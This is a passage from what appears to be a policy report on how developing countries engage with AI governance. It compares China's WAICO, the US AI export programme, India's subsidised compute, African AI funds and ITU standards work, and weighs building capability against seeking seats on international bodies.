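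Governments have several reasons to join. Chinese developers already supply the most capable open-weight models, and China presents itself as a partner that helps countries build their own abilities. Signing requires little of them and may bring training or investment later. They can also cite their membership when they bargain with Washington.

Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO an "optics exercise" without clear commitments, and said it had no Western members and few African ones. The critics were wrong about Africa, since at least 13 African countries had signed by the end of July, about a third of the membership. Their point about commitments is stronger. One suggestion was that China has so far built more capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy, and Sunbird's use of Qwen in Uganda supports this.

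Dependence is a more serious worry than lack of substance. A health ministry whose engineers trained in Shanghai, whose software follows WAICO's standards and whose servers came from a Chinese supplier would find it very expensive to switch. It might hesitate to publish poor test results for a Chinese model. Before ratifying, a country that has signed can still protect itself by finding out how members vote, who appoints the staff and who pays the budget. If China pays for nearly everything, formal equality among the members will not mean much.

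### The US export programme

The United States offers technology more than membership. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, each put together by a group of companies. A package includes chips, data centres, models, security and applications for places such as hospitals or farms. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and help dealing with foreign officials. In February 2026 it added a Tech Corps, a branch of the Peace Corps that sends volunteers to help countries use the technology.

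This could put working machines in a country much faster than a UN committee could. The package comes from companies that know how to run data centres, and lenders have a reason to check that it works. But the buyer must repay any loan and keep paying for licences, power and repairs. The programme's stated purposes include spreading American technology and standards and reducing other countries' dependence on America's rivals. A sale to Ghana would serve those purposes even if no Ghanaian learned to run the system.

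The June suspension of Anthropic's models weakened the offer. Afterwards, according to Tanner and colleagues, many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips, minerals and AI, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to frontier models. The group had 24 signatories by the end of June, with Argentina, El Salvador and Kazakhstan among the newest. Its first call for projects offered three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total. The money is for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with Panama's ports, and would not fund training in how to test models.

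Kazakhstan signed up to both Pax Silica and WAICO within a month. For now, a developing country does not have to choose between them, and accepting help from both sides makes it harder for either to dictate terms. A government can more easily work with both if it requires its data and software to run with more than one supplier's chips and models. Sunbird's data, for example, work with both Qwen and Gemma. However, few small countries could afford to maintain two complete systems, and both powers may eventually ask for exclusive commitments.

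### Indian processors and African billions

In India, approved researchers and start-ups already rent processors from a public pool at a subsidised price. Private data-centre companies own the processors, and the government pays up to 40% of the rental cost. Users pay about ₹65 an hour on average, less than $1. At that price, the main training stage for the largest Sunflower model would cost under $64, compared with $256 at $4 an hour. Sarvam, the largest single user, received the use of 4,096 processors and later launched its 105-billion-parameter model.

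The government does not have to repair or replace the machines, but start-ups that rely on the subsidy will face much larger bills if the subsidy ends. Spending has also been slow relative to the budget. The AI mission has about ₹104 billion over five years, and the government's revised estimates came to about ₹1.7 billion for the year to March 2025 and ₹8 billion for the following year, or roughly 9% of the total in the first two years. This does not mean the scheme is failing, because India pays for much of the compute only as people use it. Spending is still a better basis than the budget for comparing India's mission with another country's.

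Africa's best-known proposed AI fund is much further from paying for machines. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, governments resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI across the continent, using public, private and charitable money. That is 100 to 170 times what Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate funders spend each year specifically on AI in all developing countries. In his report, Guterres lists the fund among several new announcements and warns that, in several cases, the source of the money had not been clearly identified. He adds that even a fund covering all 54 African countries could leave 48 vulnerable states elsewhere without help.

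Smaller African plans may be carried out sooner. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in October that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were starting their joint AI initiative in five countries. Cassava Technologies, a private company, announced in 2025 that it would install about 12,000 Nvidia processors in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over several years. If all of them were running, Africa would gain about a third as many processors as India has in its public pool, for a similar population. Cassava also has to charge enough to cover its costs, so a university in Kampala might still need a subsidy like India's.

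### Do training and compute schemes work?

Independent evaluations of completed AI training or compute schemes are hard to find. Guterres's report claims that over 87% of graduates of a GIZ course for policymakers "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This cannot be literally true, because no single official implements a national strategy. It may mean that these graduates came from countries that adopted a strategy or took some step towards one. Even then, governments that were about to write a strategy are the most likely to send officials on the course, so the figure does not show what the course achieved.

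Research on other kinds of training gives reason for caution. In a 2017 review of job-training experiments in developing countries, the economist David McKenzie found that for every 100 people offered a place, only two or three got a job they would not otherwise have had. Courses for civil servants who already have jobs may do better, particularly if the ministry has work waiting for them. Still, the review shows that counting everyone who finds a job after a course as a success can greatly overstate the course's effect.

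Providers could get better evidence at little cost. If China received 10,000 suitable applications for its 5,000 places, it could choose by lottery and, two years later, compare how many accepted and rejected applicants were testing, buying or regulating AI. India could compare start-ups that only just qualified for subsidised processors with those that only just missed out. Sarvam's model is evidence that at least one start-up made good use of the compute, but investors might have paid for it without the subsidy.

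Results can also be a misleading measure of organisations that mainly persuade others to act. In July the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications, launched an AI for Good Global Commission. Its members include leaders of Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Amazon. It is modelled on a broadband commission from 2010, when more than two-thirds of the world was offline. Stokel-Walker points out that a quarter still is, after 15 years of that commission's work. Cheap phones probably explain most of the improvement, and nobody can tell how much the commission contributed.

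### The Finnish-Norwegian appeal and the standards bodies

Because a treaty is unlikely soon, governments have turned to smaller groups. In September 2026 Finland and Norway called for controlling frontier models through testing and common standards. A group of willing countries can move faster than all 193 UN member states. Any country whose hospitals might suffer an AI-assisted attack has a reason to support safer models.

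But signing an appeal does not give a government testers, test results or a vote on which models a company releases. Ghana, for example, would benefit from signing if the other supporters agreed to send it their results in confidence, pay for tests in Twi, and let it vote on the common standards. Without such terms, it would be endorsing standards written by countries with testing laboratories. Finland and Norway could address this by adding a budget and voting rules to the appeal's next version.

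The United States and China have made a narrow deal on AI incidents, the Center on International Cooperation reports. Any communication between them is useful if an AI agent gets out of control. Developing countries would be safer still if the two governments also warned other countries whose computers were at risk. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", so broader rules seem far off.

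Detailed rules may come from technical standards. In March 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking general-purpose models, and supporters led by a Chinese state-backed research academy are now turning it into a testing system. Stokel-Walker argues that whoever writes such tests decides what counts as safe. ITU standards are voluntary, but a ministry without its own experts may copy one into a purchasing contract, and then every supplier to that ministry has to follow it.

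Nearly every government belongs to the ITU, so a seat in this kind of work is fairly easy to get. To use it, a government needs engineers who can write a proposal and defend it against objections in several meetings. If Kenya wants the benchmark to include Kiswahili, somebody has to write the questions and show that they work. China sends many such engineers, while most developing countries send few.

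### Capability first, or seats first?

One answer is that developing countries should build technical capability before seeking seats on international bodies, because a delegate who cannot test a model has to rely on another country's evidence and will usually end up supporting whoever supplied it. Filling seats also takes up the time of scarce specialists. In July 2026 the UN network's launch, the Dialogue, the ITU's AI summit and another UN forum on digital policy all took place in Geneva within six days, and the Shanghai conference began a week later. A ministry with two AI specialists could have lost both for half the month. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (Narayanan and Danish, 2026) calls for more coherence among these processes. Holding fewer meetings would be a good first step.

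UNCTAD's 2025 report proposes building capability through a global AI hub that would coordinate technical help and technology transfer, perhaps modelled on the UN's Climate Technology Centre and Network. A government office asks the climate centre for help, such as with mapping floods, and the centre finds experts to do work worth up to $250,000. An AI hub could answer Malawi's request to test a maternity chatbot by finding graders who speak Chichewa and an institute with a testing platform.

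A hub like this has an advantage over an exporter's ready-made package because it starts from what a country needs. However, a ministry with no specialists may not know what to request, and the country loses the expert's knowledge when the expert leaves unless local staff do part of the work. The climate centre has also struggled to raise steady funding. A hub would need a reliable budget, which the UN's proposed fund still lacks.

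The case for seeking seats before training experts is that the rules will be written in the meantime. If Zambia spent ten years training engineers before it joined the discussion, others would already have settled the standards, the liability rules and the terms of any fund. Seats can also bring money. Developing countries have half the votes in the ozone fund, which they would not have if they had stayed away until they had chemists.

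Kenya's experience in the safety institutes' joint tests suggests that even modest capability can make a seat more useful, and that holding a seat can help build capability. Its staff began by grading answers and went on to write tasks for the next test. A poor country could do the same by choosing one or two forums, sending the same people each time, and asking for its share of the help in the form of work those people can do at home. India and Brazil have enough specialists to take part more widely, and their support could help smaller countries get better terms from a fund or a standards body.
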